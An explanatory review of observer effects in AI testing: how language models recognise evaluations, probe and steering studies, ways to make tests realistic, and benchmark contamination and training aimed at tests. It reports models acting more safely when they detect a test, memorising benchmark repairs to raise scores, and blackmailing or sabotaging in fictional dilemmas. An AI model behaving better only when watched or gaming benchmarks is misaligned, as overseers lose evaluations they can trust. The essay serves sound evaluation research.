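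Deleting faulty items can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues warn that if test makers remove every false sentence containing "no", the word will appear mostly in true and open sentences. *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”* reports that removing items from a spatial reasoning test lowered the score of a model trained without the pictures from 44.7 to 32.0, so some of the shortcut was gone but not necessarily all of it.

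Paraphrasing a prompt several ways and averaging the answers helps reduce the effects of accidental wording, much as Mytkowicz and colleagues reduced similar effects by varying the unused text in a program's environment. Averaging cannot remove a cue that every version shares, such as the user's opinion. Boix-Adsera and Tessler also found that their irrelevant words could still affect the answers after the surrounding text was paraphrased, so they consider paraphrasing a partial defence at best.

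The simplest way to avoid cueing a model with an opinion is to word the question neutrally. "Is this proof correct?" reveals less about the user's view than "I've checked this proof and it looks right to me. Do you agree?" To test whether the opinion matters, a tester can ask the question in three fresh conversations, one with a user who thinks the proof is right, one with a user who thinks it is wrong and one with a user who gives no view. If the answers differ, the model is responding to the user as well as to the proof.

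Pfungst used questioners who didn't know the answer, and the same remedy works for prompts. One person can write the questions and follow-up messages without seeing the answers, and another can mark the results later. The follow-ups should be the same whether the model is right or wrong, such as a single request to check its work, and the number of attempts should be fixed in advance. This prevents the tester from objecting only to mistakes or stopping at a lucky guess. Nobody who contributes to the input can know the answer, including whoever writes the hidden instructions or chooses the documents the model can search, because any of them could reveal it as Hans's keeper did.

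## Models that recognise they are being tested

A prompt can reveal that it is part of a test without hinting at the right answer. A model may recognise a test from a tidy multiple-choice layout, an unlikely story or a plain statement that someone is evaluating it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it.

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer in tests than it is in ordinary use. This is consistent with the claim that a model treats identical inputs alike, because a prompt that looks like a test is a different input from one that does not.

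A model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning this in its output, and may mention it without behaving differently. Researchers therefore need separate evidence on whether a model can recognise a test, whether it mentions being tested and whether it changes its behaviour.

### Can a model tell?

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. Needham and colleagues (2025) built an early benchmark from 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked nine leading models which kind each one was. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores were 0.83 overall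 and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

Li and colleagues also built a newer benchmark, with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary use. After each transcript they asked a model several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to arise naturally, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. Questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked little better than chance for another, so the researchers chose up to five for each model from a list of 20. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling the two kinds of transcript apart. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model from each of the three big American companies beat that company's older ones.

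These scores show how well models recognise tests when somebody raises the possibility. Models may notice less when nobody asks. A model that reads a finished transcript also knows how the task turned out, which it could not know partway through the task.

Smaller open models do worse. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them on 500 chat transcripts like those Needham's team used. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger raised it by about 0.07.

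Much of this ability turned out to be recognition of format. Tests usually have a distinctive format, so Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which some tests had a casual style and some ordinary requests were laid out like benchmark items. The best model reached only 0.62, and two models that had done fairly well on the transcripts, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fell to about 0.51 and 0.49. Those two labelled almost everything in benchmark format a test, including the ordinary requests.

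A model can show an observer effect by reacting only to a test's format, without recognising that it is being tested. The difference between reacting to format and recognising a test matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because testers can change a test's layout more easily than they can disguise its purpose.

### Looking for awareness in the activations

Asking a model whether it is taking a test changes its input. Researchers can avoid this by reading the model's activations, which doesn't affect the computation. They often interpret the activations with a probe, a simple formula that turns them into a score for how test-like a prompt is.

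Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair had wording such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and the other had wording such as "You are talking to a real user:", but the two otherwise matched. A network computes in stages called layers. At each layer, the researchers recorded the activations at the end of every prompt and averaged the differences within the pairs:

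v = (1/16) × Σ [a(test prompt) − a(user prompt)]

Here a is the list of activations, and v is the direction in which they move when a prompt mentions evaluation. A new prompt x then gets the score

s(x) = a(x) · v / |v|

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products, and |v| is the length of v. Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (5, 2) for the test prompts and (2, 6) for the user prompts. Then v is (3, −4) and its length is 5. A new prompt with activations (4, 1) scores (12 − 4)/5 = 1.6, and one with activations (1, 5) scores (3 − 20)/5 = −3.4, so the probe rates the 1.6 prompt as more test-like. (The researchers subtracted in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign.)

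The probe was tested on six open models, using prompts from an honesty test and from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Its AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, but at some other layers it did worse than guessing.

A probe can detect a prompt's format instead of its purpose. According to Nayan and colleagues, Devbunova (2026) found that probes trained on benchmark items and ordinary chats mostly detected format. Training on prompts in which format and purpose varied separately recovered a real signal. Heidari and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using matched pairs to build their probe, but the prompts they then tested it on still differed in subject, style and length, any of which could have helped or hindered it.

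When Nayan and colleagues reworded a set of questions about whether a model was under test, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, the rewording kept the meaning of each question, so a probe that relied on subject matter could also have scored this well.

Another difficulty is that the labels only record where a prompt came from. A real user may be testing the model, and a model may treat a benchmark item as an ordinary request. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) wanted to label what the model itself had recognised. They used a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B that puts a mark in its answer when it treats a prompt as a test. When they told this model that nobody was evaluating it, the mark appeared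 in less than 1% of answers, even on exam questions where it had appeared almost every time.

The researchers then tried to predict the mark from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, and a probe made from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used had a median of 0.49. That probe reached 0.93 on one set, but the prompts in that set began with "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the mark with an AUROC of 0.97. Two other, more elaborate ways of reading activations were also unreliable.

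This result is a good reason not to treat a probe's score as a measurement of what a model has recognised in a particular conversation. It does not prove that probes fail in general, because the mark appeared mostly on exam-style questions and seldom on dangerous requests, so it may reflect a different kind of recognition from the one the probes are meant to detect.

### Does it say so?

Models that write a reasoning trace sometimes remark that a prompt looks like a test. Heidari and colleagues gave their six models 1,000 prompts from the honesty test, three times each. They had GPT-5.4 rate every response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (openly adapting to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0.

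The probe barely predicted these ratings. The correlation was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them a randomly chosen direction did better. But all the prompts in this comparison were test items and hardly any responses scored above 0, so the probe had little variation to predict.

The researchers also steered models by adding the probe's direction to the activations during writing. In three of the four models they steered, steering towards "evaluation" raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The direction therefore affects how much a model writes about tests, even though the probe's readings are poor predictors of when it will do so.

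The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that a newer model can recognise tests more often but mention them less. When the institute asked after a task whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5% of the time. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, as Donnelly and colleagues report, so someone who read only the traces would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

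Training also affects how often a model mentions being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) followed an open model, Olmo 3, through three stages of training. Such mentions were about equally common after the first stage, when the model learned from example answers, and the second, when it learned from preferences between answers. They became much more common after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify.

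A trace may also leave out a remark by chance, because the model draws its words at random. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri proposes monitoring the probabilities from which the words are drawn. If a model has a one in five chance of writing that a prompt looks like a test, the probabilities could reveal this even when it writes something else. The method may not help with models that rarely write that they recognise a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open models hardly ever mentioned a test in scenarios that gave an agent a reason to misbehave.

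### Does it act differently?

Researchers test whether awareness affects behaviour by changing how aware a model appears to be and comparing its answers, and their results differ widely. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) and the draft report *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) told models in the prompt that they were being tested. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) edited reasoning traces, as did Aranguri and Bloom (2026). Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered activations, while Feng and colleagues held some of them fixed.

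| What they changed | Researchers | Models | Effect of awareness on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Garg and colleagues | Four open models | 13.8 percentage points more refusals of harmful requests |
| Prompt | Jonnalagadda | Six models from different companies | One refused 5.4 points more often and one 6.7 points less often, with no reliable change in four |
| Trace | Knecht and colleagues | Eight open models | Mostly small or negligible |
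| Trace | Aranguri and Bloom | Kimi K2.5 | More refusals |
| Activations | Abdelnabi and Salem | Several reasoning models | Different sizes and directions |
| Activations | Feng and colleagues | QwQ-32B | Fewer refusals after they suppressed awareness |

### Announcing the test

Garg and colleagues put a note before each request, in English and five Indian languages. The baseline note only called the model a helpful assistant. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 2.5 percentage points when the note added that responses were logged to improve the service, by 7.1 points when it said that an AI safety team would review the logs, and by 13.8 points when it announced a formal safety test. The models ran without reasoning traces, so they did not have to write about the test to react to it.

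Besides revealing the test, a note about a safety review may suggest that the request is dangerous and that the reviewers want a refusal. These cues resemble the demand characteristics that Orne described in experiments on people. But the models did not refuse indiscriminately, since refusals of harmless requests rose by only 3.9 points.

Nayan and colleagues tested the effect of two opposite statements on 35 models. With neither statement, the models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If the models complied less only because they believed they were being tested, the second statement should not have lowered compliance too. Both statements may have made the request seem more serious.

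De Quidt and colleagues' method of pushing people in both directions would fail here, because both pushes lowered compliance. Nayan and colleagues found this effect only when another language model judged the responses. When they searched the responses for stock phrases instead, they found almost no change.

Jonnalagadda gave models a note saying that the conversation was an evaluation, that safety researchers would review it, and that they would compare it with behaviour in ordinary use. The note made Qwen3-235B refuse more often and Claude Opus 4.7 less often, but none of its three claims had a detectable effect by itself. In earlier experiments on other prompts, the shifts were much larger: refusals rose by about 22 points for Qwen and fell by about 34 for Claude. Those figures came from subsets of only 92 and 65 prompts. Later samples showed shifts in the same directions, but the sizes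 remain uncertain.

With no announcement that they were being tested, all six models still refused prompts from tests more often than prompts from ordinary use, by 7.5 to 13 points. This is weaker evidence of awareness than it may seem, because test prompts often ask for more harmful things.

Telling a model that it is being evaluated can also affect its style. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, had copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether AI is conscious. The variety of their vocabulary grew by about 25% over a debate when the prompt described university researchers as evaluating them, and by about 18% when it described the researchers as an audience that was not evaluating them. There were only 20 debates in each condition, so the evidence for this difference is modest, and the difference has no obvious bearing on safety.

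### Editing the reasoning trace

Knecht and colleagues inserted a sentence about being tested into traces that lacked one, then let the model continue. For comparison, they inserted sentences in which the model reflected on its own thinking without mentioning a test. They also cut traces off before the first mention of a test and had the model try again until it finished without mentioning one. The questions covered safety, misbehaviour by AI systems, moral dilemmas and political opinions.

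They measured the change in answers with Cohen's w:

w = √( Σ (p₁ − p₀)² / p₀ )

The sum runs over the kinds of answer, such as "refuses" and "complies". For each kind, p₀ is its share of answers without the statement and p₁ is its share with it. If refusals rose from 50% to 53%, w would be 0.06. According to Jonnalagadda, 0.06 was the largest overall effect on any of the four sets of questions when the researchers inserted the sentence partway through the trace. Removing mentions had an effect of at most 0.12, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 56%.

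A remark about testing at the very start of the trace made models give non-committal answers to political questions 11.3 percentage points more often. The same remark a third of the way through made almost no difference, possibly because the answer was largely settled by then.

The experiment could also have missed some effects. A model that no longer mentions a test may still recognise it, and models often mentioned the test again after the researchers had removed the first remark. The models also gave few harmful answers to begin with, so awareness of the test could not have made them look much safer. Some larger shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the averages over all eight models.

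Aranguri and Bloom found a clearer effect when they edited Kimi K2.5's traces on FORTRESS, a set of dangerous requests. According to Bharadwaj's summary, they concluded that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. Knecht's team also tested Kimi K2.5, so the disagreement probably comes more from the questions or the editing than from the choice of model.

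The effect of recognising a test may also depend on what the model thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated remarks in Qwen3-32B's traces that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied with the FORTRESS requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when the remark was about ability than when it was about boundaries. If the remarks influence the answers, combining the two kinds could hide a large effect of each.

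Jonnalagadda's results show how a small sample can mislead. At first, Qwen's refusals seemed to rise 22 percentage points more on prompts where the announcement had also made its trace mention a test. When he repeated the analysis on new prompts, the difference was −1.7 points, indistinguishable from zero.

### Changing the activations

Steering can affect a model's unstated awareness of being tested as well as what it writes. Nayan and colleagues report that Abdelnabi and Salem raised the share of QwQ-32B's responses that mentioned a test from 17.8% to 58.0% by adding a direction to the model's activations, and cut it to 0.8% by subtracting that direction. The effect on compliance with requests varied between models.

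However, a direction associated with awareness may also affect refusal directly, so steering could make a model refuse less even if its beliefs about the test made no difference. Feng and colleagues investigated this in QwQ-32B by finding thousands of activations that were unusually high or low while the trace mentioned a test. Holding these activations at their normal values almost eliminated mentions of a test and also reduced refusals.

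Refusals fell even on questions where the trace did not mention a test either before or after the change. Fixing 30,000 activations lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing the same number of random activations lowered it only to 54.5%. Removing written remarks about a test could not have caused the drop to 46.4%, because these traces contained none.

To divide up the overall fall in refusals, the researchers ran the questions again with the same activations fixed but with their direct push towards refusal restored. Let A be the refusal rate in the ordinary run, B the rate with the activations fixed, and C the rate with the push restored. Then

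B − A = (B − C) + (C − A)

The direct effect on refusal, B − C, accounted for 48 to 57% of the fall. The researchers split the rest by whether the original trace had mentioned a test. Responses that had mentioned one contributed 4 to 10%, an amount too small to distinguish from zero. The others contributed 39 to 47%. Unstated awareness in those responses could explain at most that share, since other internal changes may also have contributed.

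Steering experiments do not always support the worry that models behave more safely when they think they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at several layers. Pushing it towards "deployment", or ordinary use, made it safer by 7.5 percentage points on a set of harmful requests, and pushing it towards "evaluation" made it less safe by the same amount. Random directions did not reproduce these effects.

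The conflicting results make more sense if a model's written remarks about being tested have little influence of their own. Editing a reasoning trace partway through mainly changes what the model has stated. Telling the model it is being tested, or steering it, can also change recognition it hasn't stated, but these methods can make a request seem more dangerous or act directly on refusal. Tests can certainly change what some models do, but it is uncertain how much of the change comes from the model believing it is being tested, because none of these experiments has isolated that effect.

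### What developers and outside testers report

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Citing the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li and colleagues report that in one kind of test scenario, the share of responses that mentioned testing rose from 20% to 80% during training. The rate across all tests may have been different.

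Anthropic also steered Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing some of the features, or patterns in its activations, that had become more prominent during alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reports that suppressing a feature for fake or suspicious content sharply reduced mentions of testing and increased misaligned behaviour. He thinks this is what one would expect if the model's good behaviour partly depended on recognising tests.

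The result fits that explanation but does not establish it. The features had become prominent during alignment training, so suppressing them might undo some of what the training taught. Suppressing them could also affect behaviour directly, as Feng and colleagues later found with refusals in a different model.

Apollo declined to give a verdict on the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. The system card, cited by Heidari and colleagues, explains that the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo considered its own evaluations unreliable. The same model seldom mentioned tests in the UK AI Security Institute's study. The two organisations used different tests, and may have used different versions of the model, so a rate of stated awareness is hard to interpret without knowing which tests produced it.

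Test awareness also makes successive models harder to compare. Suppose a new model scores the same as its predecessor on a set of alignment tests but recognises tests more often. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, it could match the older model's scores while behaving worse in ordinary use.

### Making tests more realistic

One remedy is to remove the cues that let a model recognise a test, which is possible for at least some kinds of work. Testers have built simulated coding tasks that leading models could hardly distinguish from records of people's real work with Claude Code, a programming tool.

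Adding realistic detail may not be enough to stop a model from recognising a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. An invented company can have convincing emails and a full staff list, but a model may still recognise the test if the files it needs also happen to contain a perfect opportunity for blackmail. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness even in capable models.

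Removing cues that reveal a test can also alter the behaviour under test. A model may plan differently without instructions to reflect, whether or not it suspects a test. When Nayan and colleagues paraphrased questions about whether a model was under test, even the mildest rewording significantly reduced the accuracy of 13 out of 36 models. Testers can check for such side effects by making a second version that has as many changes but keeps the suspected cue. If both versions change the results equally, removing the cue was probably not the reason.

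Some tests are hard to make realistic because the situations they cover are rare. Developers want to know what an agent would do with a chance to cause serious harm, but agents seldom get one in ordinary work. Removing the chance would make the task more plausible, but then developers couldn't test how the agent responds to it.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers can instead take a real conversation, delete the model's last reply and have a different model write a new one. The user's words then come from ordinary use rather than an invented scenario. Williams and colleagues proposed this method, and Li and colleagues examined one of its weaknesses.

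The new model sees earlier replies that a different model wrote. Li and colleagues had six models rate how test-like ordinary conversations seemed, including their own conversations and those of the other five. All six rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, and the researchers traced this mainly to writing style. The original model still had a similar influence even after they regenerated the last nine messages.

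One recommendation for replay tests is to use conversations with an older model from the same family, or with another model whose conversations look about as natural. This makes the history more familiar to the new model, but the new model might have steered the conversation elsewhere from the beginning. Replay shows only how it responds where the old conversation left off. For an agent, the testers also have to reproduce the files, websites and other surroundings that existed at the time.

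Some real conversations look like tests. Donnelly and colleagues found that the unmodified Qwen3.5-27B remarked on a possible test of its intentions or limits in 9.5% of a sample from WildChat, and on an exam-style question in 7.5%. Some users test chatbots, and others paste in their homework. A good replay should therefore produce about as much test awareness as ordinary use does, and a rate of zero would be a sign that the sample was unusual.

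Replay also needs very large samples to find rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 conversations on average, a replay of 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of missing it. Testers could select conversations that seem likely to trigger such behaviour, but the results would no longer show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

### Steering the model away from awareness

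Testers who can access a model's activations can steer it towards treating a test prompt as real without changing the prompt. This avoids having to disguise the test, but it changes the model. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made Qwen3-32B return empty responses at some layers. Milder steering can produce fluent answers that still differ from what the unsteered model would write in ordinary use.

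Feng and colleagues suggest suppressing the model's awareness of being tested while preserving the activations' direct effect on refusal. In their experiment, this restored about half of the lost refusals and kept mentions of testing low. The method corrects only for the side effect they looked for. Testers can look for others by steering in random directions of the same strength and by checking that the model still does well on harmless tasks, but steering may change the model's honesty or caution without lowering its score on a task such as arithmetic.

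A fall in mentions also does not prove that steering has worked. When Donnelly and colleagues steered their model towards "deployment", its special mark still appeared on 90.6% of one set of exam questions, compared with 99.7% before. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that nobody was evaluating the model reduced the figure to 0.1%. That model had learned to connect the mark with evaluation. In other models, the same sentence could raise suspicion of a test, because ordinary users rarely say that they are not testing the model.

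## Published tests and results that change later models

An observer who tests a language model leaves its weights unchanged but can still influence later models. Developers use the results to adjust how they train the next version. Test items and articles about tests also end up on web pages that developers collect as training data.

### Measures that become targets

Social scientists described this kind of problem in people half a century ago. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, pointed out in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, wrote soon afterwards that the more a number matters to decisions, the more people will distort both the number and the activity it was supposed to track. A school that drills its pupils on last year's exam paper may raise their marks without teaching them much.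 If it cancels history lessons to make time for the drills, the exam has also made their education worse.

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a related process he called looping. People learn how experts classify them and change in response, and the experts then have to revise the classification. One of his examples was multiple personality. As the diagnosis became well known, patients showed more of the symptoms doctors expected, and doctors changed their account of the condition.

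Developers may train language models on newspaper articles about those models, and they may also change a model because of what a test revealed. Either may change the quantity that the test was meant to measure, such as programming ability or honesty, or it may change only the score.

### Test items in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data. A prominent case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task comes from a real bug in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. The projects and the original fixes are public, and many developers train models on them.

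OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its researchers noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks they considered almost impossible. In one task, from the Django project, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning trace, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

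To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced exact details of some repairs or task descriptions. But GPT-5 had the answers, so it could have given them away as Hans's questioners did. Another model checked the strongest cases for leaks, but some hints still revealed a good deal. For example, GPT-5.2 was told that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", which suggests most of the repair. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification code, yet it produced details of the description, the corrected code and the line numbers, which it could hardly have guessed.

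Contamination did more damage because many of the tasks were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved reliably, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests imported a function called "get_annotation", but that name did not appear in the task description. A good programmer would fail unless she happened to choose the same name, but a model that remembered the original repair could pass, raising its score without having become better at programming. The best reported score on the whole benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI did not estimate how much of that increase came from memory.

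OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A model that passed every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. It may have remembered the repairs, but there are other explanations. For example, some tasks were broken because their tests were too lenient, so a model could pass them even with an incomplete repair.

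### Detecting contamination

A developer can search its own training data for test items. Few companies publish their data, so outsiders usually have to look for traces in what the model writes. The clearest trace is recitation. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that some models can recreate a benchmark's questions from its name alone. Claude Opus 4.6 has identified a published benchmark while taking it. A model's own statements are weaker evidence. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes a model that often wrote that it remembered test tasks, but he did not know why it wrote this.

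A model can also benefit from having trained on a text that it cannot recite. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) look for these fainter traces of training by asking a model to predict the same word in a document twice, the second time after showing it passages from similar documents in the same collection. These passages tend to help if the document is new to the model and hinder if the model has memorised it.

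At most positions the extra passages make no difference, so the researchers count only the positions where a right prediction becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes right:

contamination score = hurt / (hurt + helped)

In a patent text that one small model had seen in training, the passages made 11 predictions worse and improved 2, for a score of 0.85. In a newer patent text, they made 1 prediction worse and improved 10, for a score of 0.09.

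Checking 16 positions in each of 100 documents takes 3,200 requests. The method distinguished seen collections from unseen ones with an average AUROC of 0.95 across 11 open models whose training data is known. Earlier methods that also used only the model's text scored between 0.56 and 0.73. But the unseen collections were all newer than the training data, so differences in date or subject may have made them easier to pick out. Lau and colleagues describe their results on commercial models as mainly exploratory.

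Failing to find contamination may only mean that the check was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest share of seen items that a check can reliably detect:

α ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

Here m is the number of items checked, and e is the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. The constant allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting real contamination. Suppose e is 0.5 and the benchmark has 500 items. Then α is about 0.22, so the model must have seen about 110 items for the check to have an 80% chance of detecting contamination. If it had seen 50, the check would miss the contamination about 70% of the time. Detecting 25 seen items in every 500 with the same 80% chance would take a benchmark of nearly 10,000 items.

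These figures are only a guide, because the formula's recommended sample sizes proved unreliable in the researchers' own trials. The researchers also cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 contamination checks were correct.

Rewording makes contamination harder to find. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on test items and found that exact copies left the strongest trace, followed by paraphrases and then by copies with the words shuffled. Removing exact copies from training data is not enough, since *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) warns that related material with a similar structure can also raise scores. It is then harder to tell whether the model has improved or only its score has. A model that has practised on thousands of similar problems may have learned a method that works on new ones, as people do with arithmetic. Testing it on problems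 from a different source would help show how far the method carries over.

### Changes to hosted models

Companies often quietly repair behaviour that tests have exposed, as Holtzman and colleagues complained. A repair can change the quantity a test is meant to measure or only the score. Suppose a researcher publishes 20 prompts that get a chatbot to reveal private addresses. The company could block those 20 prompts, which would improve the chatbot's score on them but have little effect on its response to others. It could instead train the model to protect private information in general, which would change the quantity itself. The researcher can't tell which repair the company made by repeating the published prompts, but she can by testing another 20 that she kept private.

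Later studies confirm that hosted models change, but they don't show that published tests are the reason. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. Because these probabilities fluctuate with server load, they compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and flagged only large shifts.

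They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights can be downloaded. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services. The method can detect a single step of further training, but it cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. Two providers would not discuss the suspected changes, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

A model's name may also refer to different models over time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "product drift", in which a provider replaces the model behind a name, from "version drift", in which the provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives an example of replacement in which the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A researcher who repeated a test under that name might have measured two different models without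 knowing it.

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the model the company had tested. Anthropic came closest by naming the exact version it had evaluated, but customers still had to take the company's word that its servers were running that version with the same hidden instructions and filters. An improved score could therefore come from a better model, a new filter or a different model.

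### Training on cases like the test

Developers can train for a test without using any of its items. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained copies of the model on responses in which the AI did not misbehave.

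| Training data | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, nearly three times as much | about 1% |

The direct training improved the score on the dilemmas but did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. There was little sign of change in the broader tendency that the dilemmas were meant to measure. Similarly, after training on such dilemmas, the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that direct training can hide a problem without solving it.

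Training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own worked better. This approach matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much training text, and the model also did better on the audits. The improvement therefore extended beyond the original test, although the audits cover only some of the situations a model might face.

Without the separate audits, the two kinds of training would have looked equally good. But developers can also turn a separate test into a target by using it repeatedly to choose between versions. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good sets of training data, and chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will, on average, be about 3.7 points above the true level. The chosen model will probably score lower on a fresh test, even though the team never trained on the test items.

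### Writing about tests

Research papers, news stories and forum posts describe how researchers test models, and some include the full scenario. A model trained on this material may learn what a test looks like even if its training data contains no test items. For their main experiments, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have learned about it that way.

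The same researchers changed how a model acts by training it on texts about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about AI systems behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers suspect that models originally learned to behave badly from science fiction. If so, news stories about blackmailing AI systems could encourage the behaviour they describe, in a loop similar to the one Hacking described. But the researchers used a large, purpose-made collection in a separate stage of training, and a few news stories scattered among billions of web pages may have much less effect.

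Models may also learn to recognise tests from what people write about them. Heidari and colleagues found that the activations of two Olmo 3 models already distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones before developers had trained the models to follow instructions. Training on example answers strengthened the distinction. In the smaller model, it also raised the share of responses with any sign of test awareness from 0.5% to 3.7%. These results do not show that articles about tests were responsible, since a model could learn the difference from exam papers and ordinary conversations.

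The 2026 study *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* links knowledge of test design to safer scores. A model with this knowledge might recognise tests more easily and behave better only during them, or texts about safety tests might teach it what developers consider harmful, which could improve its behaviour everywhere. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train one copy of a model on texts about test design and another on texts about safety that never mention tests, then compare the copies on obvious tests and on requests taken from ordinary use.

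### Protecting tests and checking results

Keeping a test private keeps its items off the web, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. This is a serious drawback, given how many faults reviewers found in the two public programming benchmarks. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses privately written tasks and trained graders, an approach OpenAI describes as resource-intensive. Using a private test can also expose it, because anyone who tests a hosted model has to send the questions to the company that runs it. A test's owner could let a few independent reviewers inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement, though everyone else would still have to trust those reviewers.

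Test makers can also publish items behind a password or add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers find the items and remove them from their training data. These measures let outsiders read the test, but they work only if developers filter their data carefully and people do not repost the items without the string.

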